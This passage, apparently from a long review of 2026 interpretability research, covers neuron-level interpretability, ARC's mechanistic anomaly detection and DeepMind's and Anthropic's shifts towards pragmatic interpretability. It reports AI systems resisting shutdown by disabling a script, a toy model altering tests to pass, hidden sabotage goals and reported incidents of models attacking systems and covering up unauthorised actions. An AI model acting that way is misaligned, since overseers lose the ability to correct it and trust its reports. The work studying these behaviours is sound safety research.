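The last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised the passages already seen would be unlikely to lead to passages that activate the neuron more strongly. The first test is easier than it sounds, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. The pruning result shows that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance on average. That is little help in listing everything a model might do, because a behaviour that occurs in one text in a million could disappear without noticeably changing the average loss.

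The choice of texts therefore matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in new situations. The post proposes trying prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, nonsense text, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

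Another doubt is that the number of neurons to explain may grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Someone explaining how a model handled a token has to deal with the number, not the share. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also leaves out one expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons.

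Researchers outside Goodfire have nevertheless found support for the general claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that MLP neurons can be as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking tool and a question about a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

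This method might miss some of the difficulty, since a neuron can contribute clearly to a model's behaviour even when that behaviour also depends on thousands of other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of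 removing it.

These arguments allow for some superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has a greater need to save space. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still have to untangle the information that passes between them.

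Some researchers think even Goodfire's weaker claims go too far. According to an October 2026 newsroomamerica.com summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because a person can know what most words in a book mean without following its argument.

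Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to the tests that outsiders have repeated, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

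### Explanations that no person has to read

If people can't read enough of a model, AI systems could do the reading. Olah was reluctant to rely on this, partly for aesthetic reasons, and compared such an explanation to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which is correct but too long for a person to follow. Olah's more practical worry was that the AI doing the audit might fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

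ARC proposes that a fixed algorithm, rather than a person or another AI, should interpret the explanation of a network. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical explanation in a formal language, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The algorithm would use the explanation to calculate how often the network will do something, such as produce a catastrophic output. People would need to trust the algorithm, but they wouldn't have to understand the explanation.

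A heuristic explanation of a network's behaviour describes structure in the network that an algorithm can use to deduce roughly how often the behaviour occurs. The deduction starts from the weights, as a proof would, instead of generalising from examples. But a heuristic explanation can also assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection, which a proof can't do, so later discoveries can overturn it. ARC's recent posts mostly use "mechanistic" for explanations and estimates of this kind.

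A single neuron's average output can be calculated without running it on examples. Suppose two inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Averaging the outputs for a million random inputs would give about the same answer. In later layers, the totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly and become related to each other, so ARC's algorithms keep track of more statistics and accept some error.

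Winer says mechanistic estimates differ from others in never assuming that a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. This rule applies to every part of the network as well as to the whole. It matters for deception because a deceptive model may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. Winer admits that ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic".

### A rare failure in a toy network

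Imagine a network that writes code and passes a task in one of two ways. Neuron p has the value 1 if the code is correct, and neuron q has the value 1 if the network has altered the tests. The network passes if p + q is at least 1. Three earlier neurons control the cheating:

q = ReLU(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − 2)

Each t is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three conditions are that the task is unusually hard, the test file is editable, and nobody will review the result. Because of the −2, q is 1 only when all three hold.

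Suppose that each condition holds on one input in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in a billion, and developers who tested the network a million times would almost certainly never see it cheat. But an explanation of how q works lets an algorithm multiply the three rates, and estimating those rates takes far fewer runs than finding an input where all three conditions hold. Neyman and colleagues give a similar example with rates of one in a million, where sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs and their method about three million. A fully mechanistic estimate would also derive the separate rates from the weights and a description of the inputs, without any runs.

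Now suppose that one earlier neuron switches on both t₁ and t₂, so those two conditions always occur together. The network then cheats on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million, which is a thousand times more often than the first estimate. That estimate was too low because the explanation had missed this connection. Winer hopes to avoid such gaps by detecting structure as training adds it, instead of searching for it in the finished network.

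The same explanation can flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. During training, every pass came from p, because q was always 0. For each new output, an algorithm can therefore set q to 0 and check whether the network still passes:

| What happened | p | q | Result | Result with q set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | 1 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| The code is wrong and the tests are untouched | 0 | 0 | Fail | Fail |
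| The code is wrong and the tests are altered | 0 | 1 | Pass | Fail |

In the last row, the pass depends on a route that didn't contribute to passes during training, so the algorithm raises an alarm. It doesn't require a description of what q represents or a rule against altering tests. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would also raise false alarms, because a network that solved a problem in a new but honest way would pass for an unusual reason too.

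An explanation like this would never include a statement in words that a model was trying to deceive anyone. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what ARC would learn about a chess program that sometimes chose not to play well. Someone replying on ARC's behalf said that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, since the explanation would have to include whatever made trying to win effective. Similarly, if a model began trying to take control, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something terrible should jump. The person replying conceded that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

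Besides a good estimator, a real version would need a specification of which outcomes count as catastrophic and a description of the inputs the model will receive. Three rates describe the inputs to the toy network, but nobody has a comparable description of the messages people send to ChatGPT. Winer lists such a description among the ingredients ARC still needs.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, sees this programme as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Penalising a model for behaving badly may teach it to avoid penalties, if necessary by preventing people from noticing what it does. A model whose goal was to be used as widely as possible would behave well in every evaluation, and training would reward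 it for doing so. If models turned out this way, more behavioural training might not help.

Christiano argues for starting this research now because there may be little time later. Other alignment work may delay the most dangerous systems, but probably only by months or years, and people would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems might do some of the research, but people could struggle to judge whether an unfamiliar solution was right.

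The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists mostly work on this assumption. When billiard balls in a simulation gather on one side of the table, for example, they expect to find out why. Neural networks look like an exception because nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it solves a certain type of maths problem, though anyone can measure it. Christiano thinks the model is just more complicated than anything people have explained so far, and he regards this bet as very likely to succeed.

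The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. People discovered most mathematical phenomena by hand and then explained them the same way. Training is an automatic search that finds far more complicated behaviours, so perhaps a similar search could find their explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The history of mathematics is only weak evidence for it, because an automatic search needs a precise measure of how good an explanation is, and ARC is still working on one.

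Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. For illustration, ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano thinks that few other projects offer as much for the same resources, and that if the bets are wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

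### Results on small networks

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its random weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm were more accurate than sampling when both used the same amount of computation, and this held over a very wide range of amounts. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

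The results on rare events are closer to what ARC wants for alignment. Taking N samples gives almost no information about an event whose probability is far below 1 in N. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in N to within 30%. However, these networks were random, so their weights had not been trained to produce a particular behaviour. Hilton compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. In June 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on the algorithms for random networks with eight hidden layers.

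Even tiny trained networks have proved difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), some of which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one of these, which has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers. It has put substantial effort into another, which has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten, but has not fully understood it.

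ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of how often the network is right, which is a stricter standard than telling a plausible story about it. Without any analysis, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. That estimate is mechanistic but very poor, because training has made the network right far more often. A good explanation would account for the difference. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling for the 432-parameter network. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* has since claimed to derive this network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private, so other researchers can't check the claim.

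ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation. In 2026 ARC researchers investigated a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate could always do slightly better. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of the errors for every n is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimate could always keep this sum finite.

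The stronger conjecture is false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample shows that it isn't always possible to keep the total finite, although they had found estimates that do so for several specific problems, such as working out what fraction of possible solutions satisfies a random logical formula.

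This matters mainly because ARC had hoped to use the conjecture in place of a definition of "mechanistic". If mechanistic estimates always beat sampling in this way, AI systems could have searched for estimates that did so without knowing what the word meant. The test would have been imperfect anyway, since some methods that just sample more evenly also pass it. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a small setback for the matching sampling principle and the wider programme. They are more critical of having spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve. Since then they have put more effort into concepts and infrastructure, to prepare for using AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

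## The case for partial understanding judged by results

Researchers who aim to explain nearly everything a model computes need a way to tell, long before they finish, whether they are getting closer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in 2025 that it had been relying on a poor measure of progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team explains why it gave up on complete reverse engineering and took up what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses specific safety problems, works on them with whatever partial understanding it can get, and judges the work by measured results.

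### What reconstruction scores left open

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. The hope was that they would make every activation readable, which would have made most other interpretability work much easier. The team measured progress by how well a model still predicted text when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, for a given number of active features, and it found designs that improved this score. But six months after the 2023 Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* drew many researchers to the method, the team had learned little about whether the original hope was justified. A perfect score would have settled the question, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how much error an autoencoder could have and still be good enough to, say, expose a deceptive model.

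The scores also sounded better than they were. Researchers often reported the "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original)

Here L_original is the untouched model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. L_deleted is the loss when researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and L_rebuilt is the loss when they use the autoencoder's version instead. If the three losses are 2, 10 and 2.2, the loss recovered is 7.8/8, or 97.5%. This percentage makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because setting a layer's activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well. And for a model that already predicts well, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2 can take more than ten times as much computing power.

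Bushnaq (2024), in the forum notes *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that converting prediction quality into computing power is hard to get right, but he agreed with the general point. He added that researchers "just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

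The team learned much more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks. The autoencoders were mostly disappointing as detectors in unfamiliar situations, but they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about a person it has been asked about. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

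### Choosing a task that stands in for the goal

The team recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help advanced AI go well. Researchers usually can't work on this goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they pick a proxy task, an objective test they can run on today's models. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they were approaching the goal. Lower reconstruction error fails this criterion because nobody can say which goal it brings closer.

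Suppose researchers want to be able to tell whether a future model that put a security hole in important code did so deliberately. They collect 200 cases in which a current model wrote insecure code. In half, a secret instruction in the prompt told the model to sabotage the code and hide that it had done so, and in the rest the model made a mistake. Investigators who can't see the prompts then have to say which cases were deliberate.

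The researchers then notice a weakness in this task. A tool could do well by detecting that the model had received a secret instruction, but a model that schemed of its own accord wouldn't have received one. So they build a second version, in which they train a copy of the model to pursue sabotage and give it no secret instruction. The results below are invented.

| Method | Correct out of 200, instruction in the prompt | Correct out of 200, aim trained into the weights |
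|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 100 | 100 |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | 150 | 140 |
| Probe trained on the first version | 190 | 104 |
| Written reasoning plus a natural language autoencoder's descriptions | 155 | 165 |

The probe appears to do very well on the first version but does hardly better than guessing on the second, so it had probably learned to detect the instruction. Its success on the first version was therefore poor evidence of progress towards the goal.

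The autoencoder's descriptions add only five correct answers on the first version, which could easily be luck. If that were the only result, the researchers should count it as a failure, because reading the reasoning takes less work and does about as well. The 25 extra answers on the second version are much better evidence that looking inside the model helps. Researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement counts as a success, or they will be tempted to count any improvement as one.

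Even the second version is only a proxy, because an aim that researchers trained in deliberately may be cruder and easier to find than one that arose by accident. For this reason, the DeepMind team holds projects on toy networks and specially built models to a higher standard, although it still likes models built to have one particular safety-relevant property. It also advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on their proxy but fail at the actual goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that was lying strategically.

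### Trying the simplest method first

Once researchers have a task, the team tells them to try simple methods before inventing new ones. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe, steering, and prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer (such as "My secret plan is") and letting the model continue.

In the team's own example, a model working through maths problems on a computer learned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. Disabling a script would prevent the shutdown, and the model sometimes did this even when the prompt included the instruction "please let us shut you down". The result was alarming because it could have been an early sign of a model trying to preserve itself.

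Using internal methods on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken substantial resources, so the team began by reading the model's reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to prioritise its instruction to finish the problems or the conflicting instruction to allow the shutdown. The team tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time. A model trying to preserve itself would have had the same reason to resist under either prompt, so the result supports confusion rather than self-preservation as the explanation. It doesn't settle the question for other models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

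No interpretability tool contributed to this finding. The team accepts this, and now counts any work that uses a model's internals or tries to understand its behaviour as part of its job. It also found that prefilling was the best available method for extracting secrets from models, and that working with internals had no "inherent rigour". Complicated methods have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, which matters especially if a company will run them on a product. But the team would welcome a complicated method, including one derived from complete reverse engineering, if it beat the simple ones on an important task.

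### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, a second leading laboratory, Anthropic, announced a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that its interpretability team had historically focused on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

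One of Lindsey's reasons is that safety work now needs interpretability. Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behaviour when it occurs, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's later alignment.

Another reason is that models' written reasoning may become a worse guide to their internal reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to improve, test, and deploy monitors that read activations.

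Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Somebody then has to find out why and explain it to the public. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its situation led to the decision, which are natural questions for interpretability researchers.

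These reasons concern the demand for interpretability, not failures of the long-term plan, so Anthropic's move is only weak evidence that complete reverse engineering can't work. A company with incidents to explain would want its researchers on urgent problems even if the long-term plan was going well. The DeepMind team also cited new opportunities and challenges from rapid AI progress, along with the field's successes and failures. It thinks the strongest argument for its new approach is that the approach seems to have an impact. The team denied trying to prove its usefulness to Google, noting that people outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach.

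### A partly independent signal

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because it should be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal computation than its answers. In 2025 he rejected this argument because it holds behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers have no known correct account of a model's computation to check their findings against, and their tools miss parts of that computation even when the model isn't deceptive.

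Nanda suspects that models contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases. Interpretability tools have mostly succeeded on the clean part. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to that part, but he says he can't be sure. If he is right, partial understanding could be enough to catch most deception. But if deception can arise from the messy part, researchers could keep succeeding on their tasks without getting any closer to finding it.

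He doesn't expect any method from current research to be highly reliable against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.) He makes an exception for breakthroughs by AI systems that do research, since he can't predict what they would find. But less capable systems will come first. They could already be dangerous and should be easier to check, so a tool that helped only with them would be worth having.

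The aim is then to build the best available combination of imperfect safeguards, and interpretability is worth including because it sometimes catches problems the others miss. A probe takes little compute, so it can check every interaction and trigger a slower, more accurate check when it finds something suspicious. Interpretability tools can test whether a model passed an evaluation only because it recognised that it was being evaluated. They can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour. Because people then test these explanations in other ways, a tool can be useful for this even if many of its suggestions are wrong.

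For the portfolio, Nanda ranked monitoring models' written reasoning above interpretability because he thought it would probably bring quicker gains. Lindsey's account weakens the case for that ranking, because when models write down less of their reasoning, a monitor has to get more from their activations.

### Incriminating a model and clearing it

An unreliable tool can give strong evidence that something is wrong, even if it can give almost no evidence that everything is fine. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a tool finds signs of deception in 30% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the tool finds signs of deception in a model, the chance that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 77%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7%, because the tool misses most deceptive models.

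This advantage depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the tool also flagged 10% of honest models, a positive result would raise the chance of deception to just 25%. That could still give developers a reason to look further, but it wouldn't justify a drastic response.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations. The team therefore prefers uses that don't require high confidence in an explanation of the whole model, such as investigating a single incident. Investigators then have a particular action to explain and a few competing explanations, which they can test by changing one detail at a time and running the model again. They may find a benign explanation for the action, as the team did for Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but this wouldn't rule out deception in general.

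The companion post suggests applying the same approach to alarms from automated monitors. AI agents could investigate each alarm by varying the circumstances and examining the model's internals, which should reduce false alarms. These investigations might be too expensive to run on every interaction, but they would cost less than human investigations.

All of this starts from something a model has done. If a model behaves well until it can do serious damage, investigators have no earlier incident to study. ARC wants methods for this case, while the DeepMind team has a narrower aim and leaves it to other safeguards.

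### Curiosity and metrics

Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team that planning of this sort steers people away from important science. In Ngo's view, breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody can say in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety now aims for small improvements and no longer tries to solve misalignment. He later clarified that this second complaint was mainly about other parts of the field, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled.

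Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that some people do expect small improvements to reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens this way. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and he thinks pursuing a grand new theory might reduce the risk even more or waste a lot of time.

The team does concede to Ngo that the most valuable discoveries may come from undirected research. Its members disagree about how much of it to do, but they would like part of the field to continue with it. The team argues that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because it is the work they enjoy most, but admits that this is hard to measure. It recommends that researchers who want to explore set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then make a serious attempt to show that their findings help with some task. Someone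 who has found no such task may extend the limit once.

The team's lead example supports judging interpretability by results, but not letting a task direct the work from the start. In that example, Lindsey's group at Anthropic steered a model so that it stopped recognising tests, which made its misbehaviour visible. But Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking results at the end and not particularly helpful during the research. His group usually picks an interesting question or behaviour and experiments freely until it understands what is going on.

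Ngo's objection also draws on the history of AI. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that curiosity had helped to produce the AI systems people now worry about. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this goal aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. If this account is right, interpretability researchers competing on a benchmark might find tricks that raise their scores without learning how the model works, just as machine learning produced systems that work very well but that nobody understands.

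The team answers that a task can itself test understanding. A researcher who thinks they understand a mechanism can predict what changing it will do, then change it and check. Swapping Texas features for California ones in the Dallas example was one such test. In a more ambitious task, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

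In the hidden-goal exercise, however, the investigators could find the answer without understanding much about the model, because they could search its training data and a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Natural language autoencoders have since been tested on a harder version, a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents equipped with these autoencoders did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the training data. The autoencoders were trained to minimise reconstruction error, the same kind of quantity from which the DeepMind team had learned so little about its own progress. Reconstruction error worked as a training objective here, but the evidence that the tool was useful came from the benchmark.

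No benchmark can show whether a method will work on systems very different from today's. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. The team accepts that people who expect very different systems have more reason to prefer basic research, although they would also have to guess which findings will carry over.

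## Using interpretability to shape a model during training

An audit may find misalignment that developers can't repair. Some researchers think interpretability would help more if it guided training, so that the model never became misaligned. Nanda doubted this in 2022 because he expected training to break any tool developers built into it. Others in the group that scored his list of arguments took the opposite view.

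### Why training might need less to go right

Rohin Shah also took the opposite view. He argued that if an audit finds that a model is fine, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds it back, and someone with worse tools or less caution releases a dangerous model instead. An audit could still gain time by convincing people of the danger, but only if they were unsure beforehand, the evidence persuades most of them, and the extra time makes a difference. Using the tools in training helps only if training would otherwise produce a deceptive model and the tools remove the deception.

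Shah acknowledged that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. Three independent conditions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all holding, while two independent conditions that are each 70% likely have only a 49% chance. Critics mostly doubt that the tools would remove deception rather than just hide it.

Shah thought developers could do both, using one tool in training and another for a final audit. In March 2023 Shah added that the original argument had understated the value of audits, because competitors who know that a developer audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release and feel less pressure to race. Shah had no firm view on how this would turn out but thought it important.

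### Choosing what each example teaches

Training data often teaches a model more than its developers intend. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes looking inside a model to see what each training example would teach it, then letting it learn only what the developers want. Goodfire calls this intentional design.

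Its illustration is a text that works through maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at maths, but the model would also start talking like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire gave each feature in a sparse autoencoder a score:

score of feature i = average over tokens of [ zᵢ (dᵢ · g) ]

Here zᵢ is the feature's strength at a token and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient, g, is how much the model's loss would change if each activation at that token rose slightly. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in dᵢ and g and adding the results. A negative score means strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on the text will tend to strengthen it. Suppose at one token the maths feature has a strength of 2 and dᵢ · g is −0.3, while the pirate feature has a strength of 3 and dᵢ · g is −0.4. The scores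 are 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 and 3 × −0.4 = −1.2, so training on this token would tend to strengthen the model's pirate voice more than its maths.

Deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, and the model finds another way to learn it. Goodfire says that other algorithms let developers accept one effect of training and reject the other. It groups these algorithms under the principle of "not fighting backprop". Backprop is short for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually review every example and decide what the model being trained should learn from it.

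Goodfire's current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. They also depend on using the model's features to predict what training will change, which becomes less reliable if the features' meanings drift as the model learns. But the techniques don't require the model to store its goals in one place.

Developers can also change the training data. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models and their training data, described how Goodfire had predicted the effects of preference training before a full training run. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the one labelled better. This training had improved the general abilities of Ai2's Olmo model, but had also made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance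 with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers could then alter those pairs and test whether this reduced the problem while preserving the other improvements.

Developers already test how models respond to harmful requests, so they could have found that problem without Goodfire's method. The method is more useful for finding behavior that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, it showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas, and kill the fish. This habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could be just as hard to guess.

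Goodfire has since begun working with OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names it as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement also leaves people to decide how to change the model in response to a finding, unlike methods that make an internal signal part of what training rewards.

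### Using a probe as a reward

Suppose p(h) is a probe's estimate, from activations h, that a model is being deceptive. Developers can add it to the loss that training tries to reduce:

L = L_task + λ p(h)

L_task is the ordinary loss, and λ sets the weight of the probe's score. Training can then calculate how to change the activations to lower that score. In reinforcement learning, developers can instead make the score part of the reward for a finished answer. The model tries several answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn high rewards, but training never calculates how changing the activations would affect the probe's score.

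Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes both options and a third, in which developers add a steering vector or remove an unwanted concept's direction while the model trains. By then Nanda wanted more research on all three, because some aims may be much easier to specify using a model's internals. For instance, developers may want a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, not only because it knows someone is watching.

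All three options work only if the model represents the property in a recognisable way. Using a probe's score also works only if training changes the model's behaviour before it changes how the model represents that behaviour.

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire researchers used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find factual claims and another to estimate whether a claim was hallucinated.

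When the second probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes estimated how good the retractions and corrections were. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text written by the model being trained.

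Gemini also graded the results:

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Original model with the probes, its corrections placed in the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model with the probes, its corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model with the probes, the best of 32 corrections placed in the answer | 58% |

The 58% is therefore the result for the whole system in use, and training changed the model's unaided answers much less. Of the 58 points, 35 came from placing corrections in the answer, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become more cautious. Calculating rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate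 that using Gemini would have cost $344,000.

The probes also identified good corrections better than Gemma's own ratings did. When the researchers sampled 256 corrections from the original model and selected the one with the highest score, using the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's ratings. So Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of its corrections that was missing from its ratings.

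The experiment is good evidence that an internal signal can replace an expensive grader. It is weaker evidence about deception, because nothing in it gave Gemma an incentive to hide a false claim. Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes it made could have inflated the measured improvement, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

### Editing weights and redirecting a goal

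Developers could also change the weights directly. Barez and colleagues list knowledge editing, which changes what a model believes, among the safety applications of interpretability. A simplified version treats the weights W of one layer as a lookup table. Let k be the activations that enter the layer when the model reads "the capital of Texas", and let v be the output that leads to the answer the developers want. The edit is

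W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

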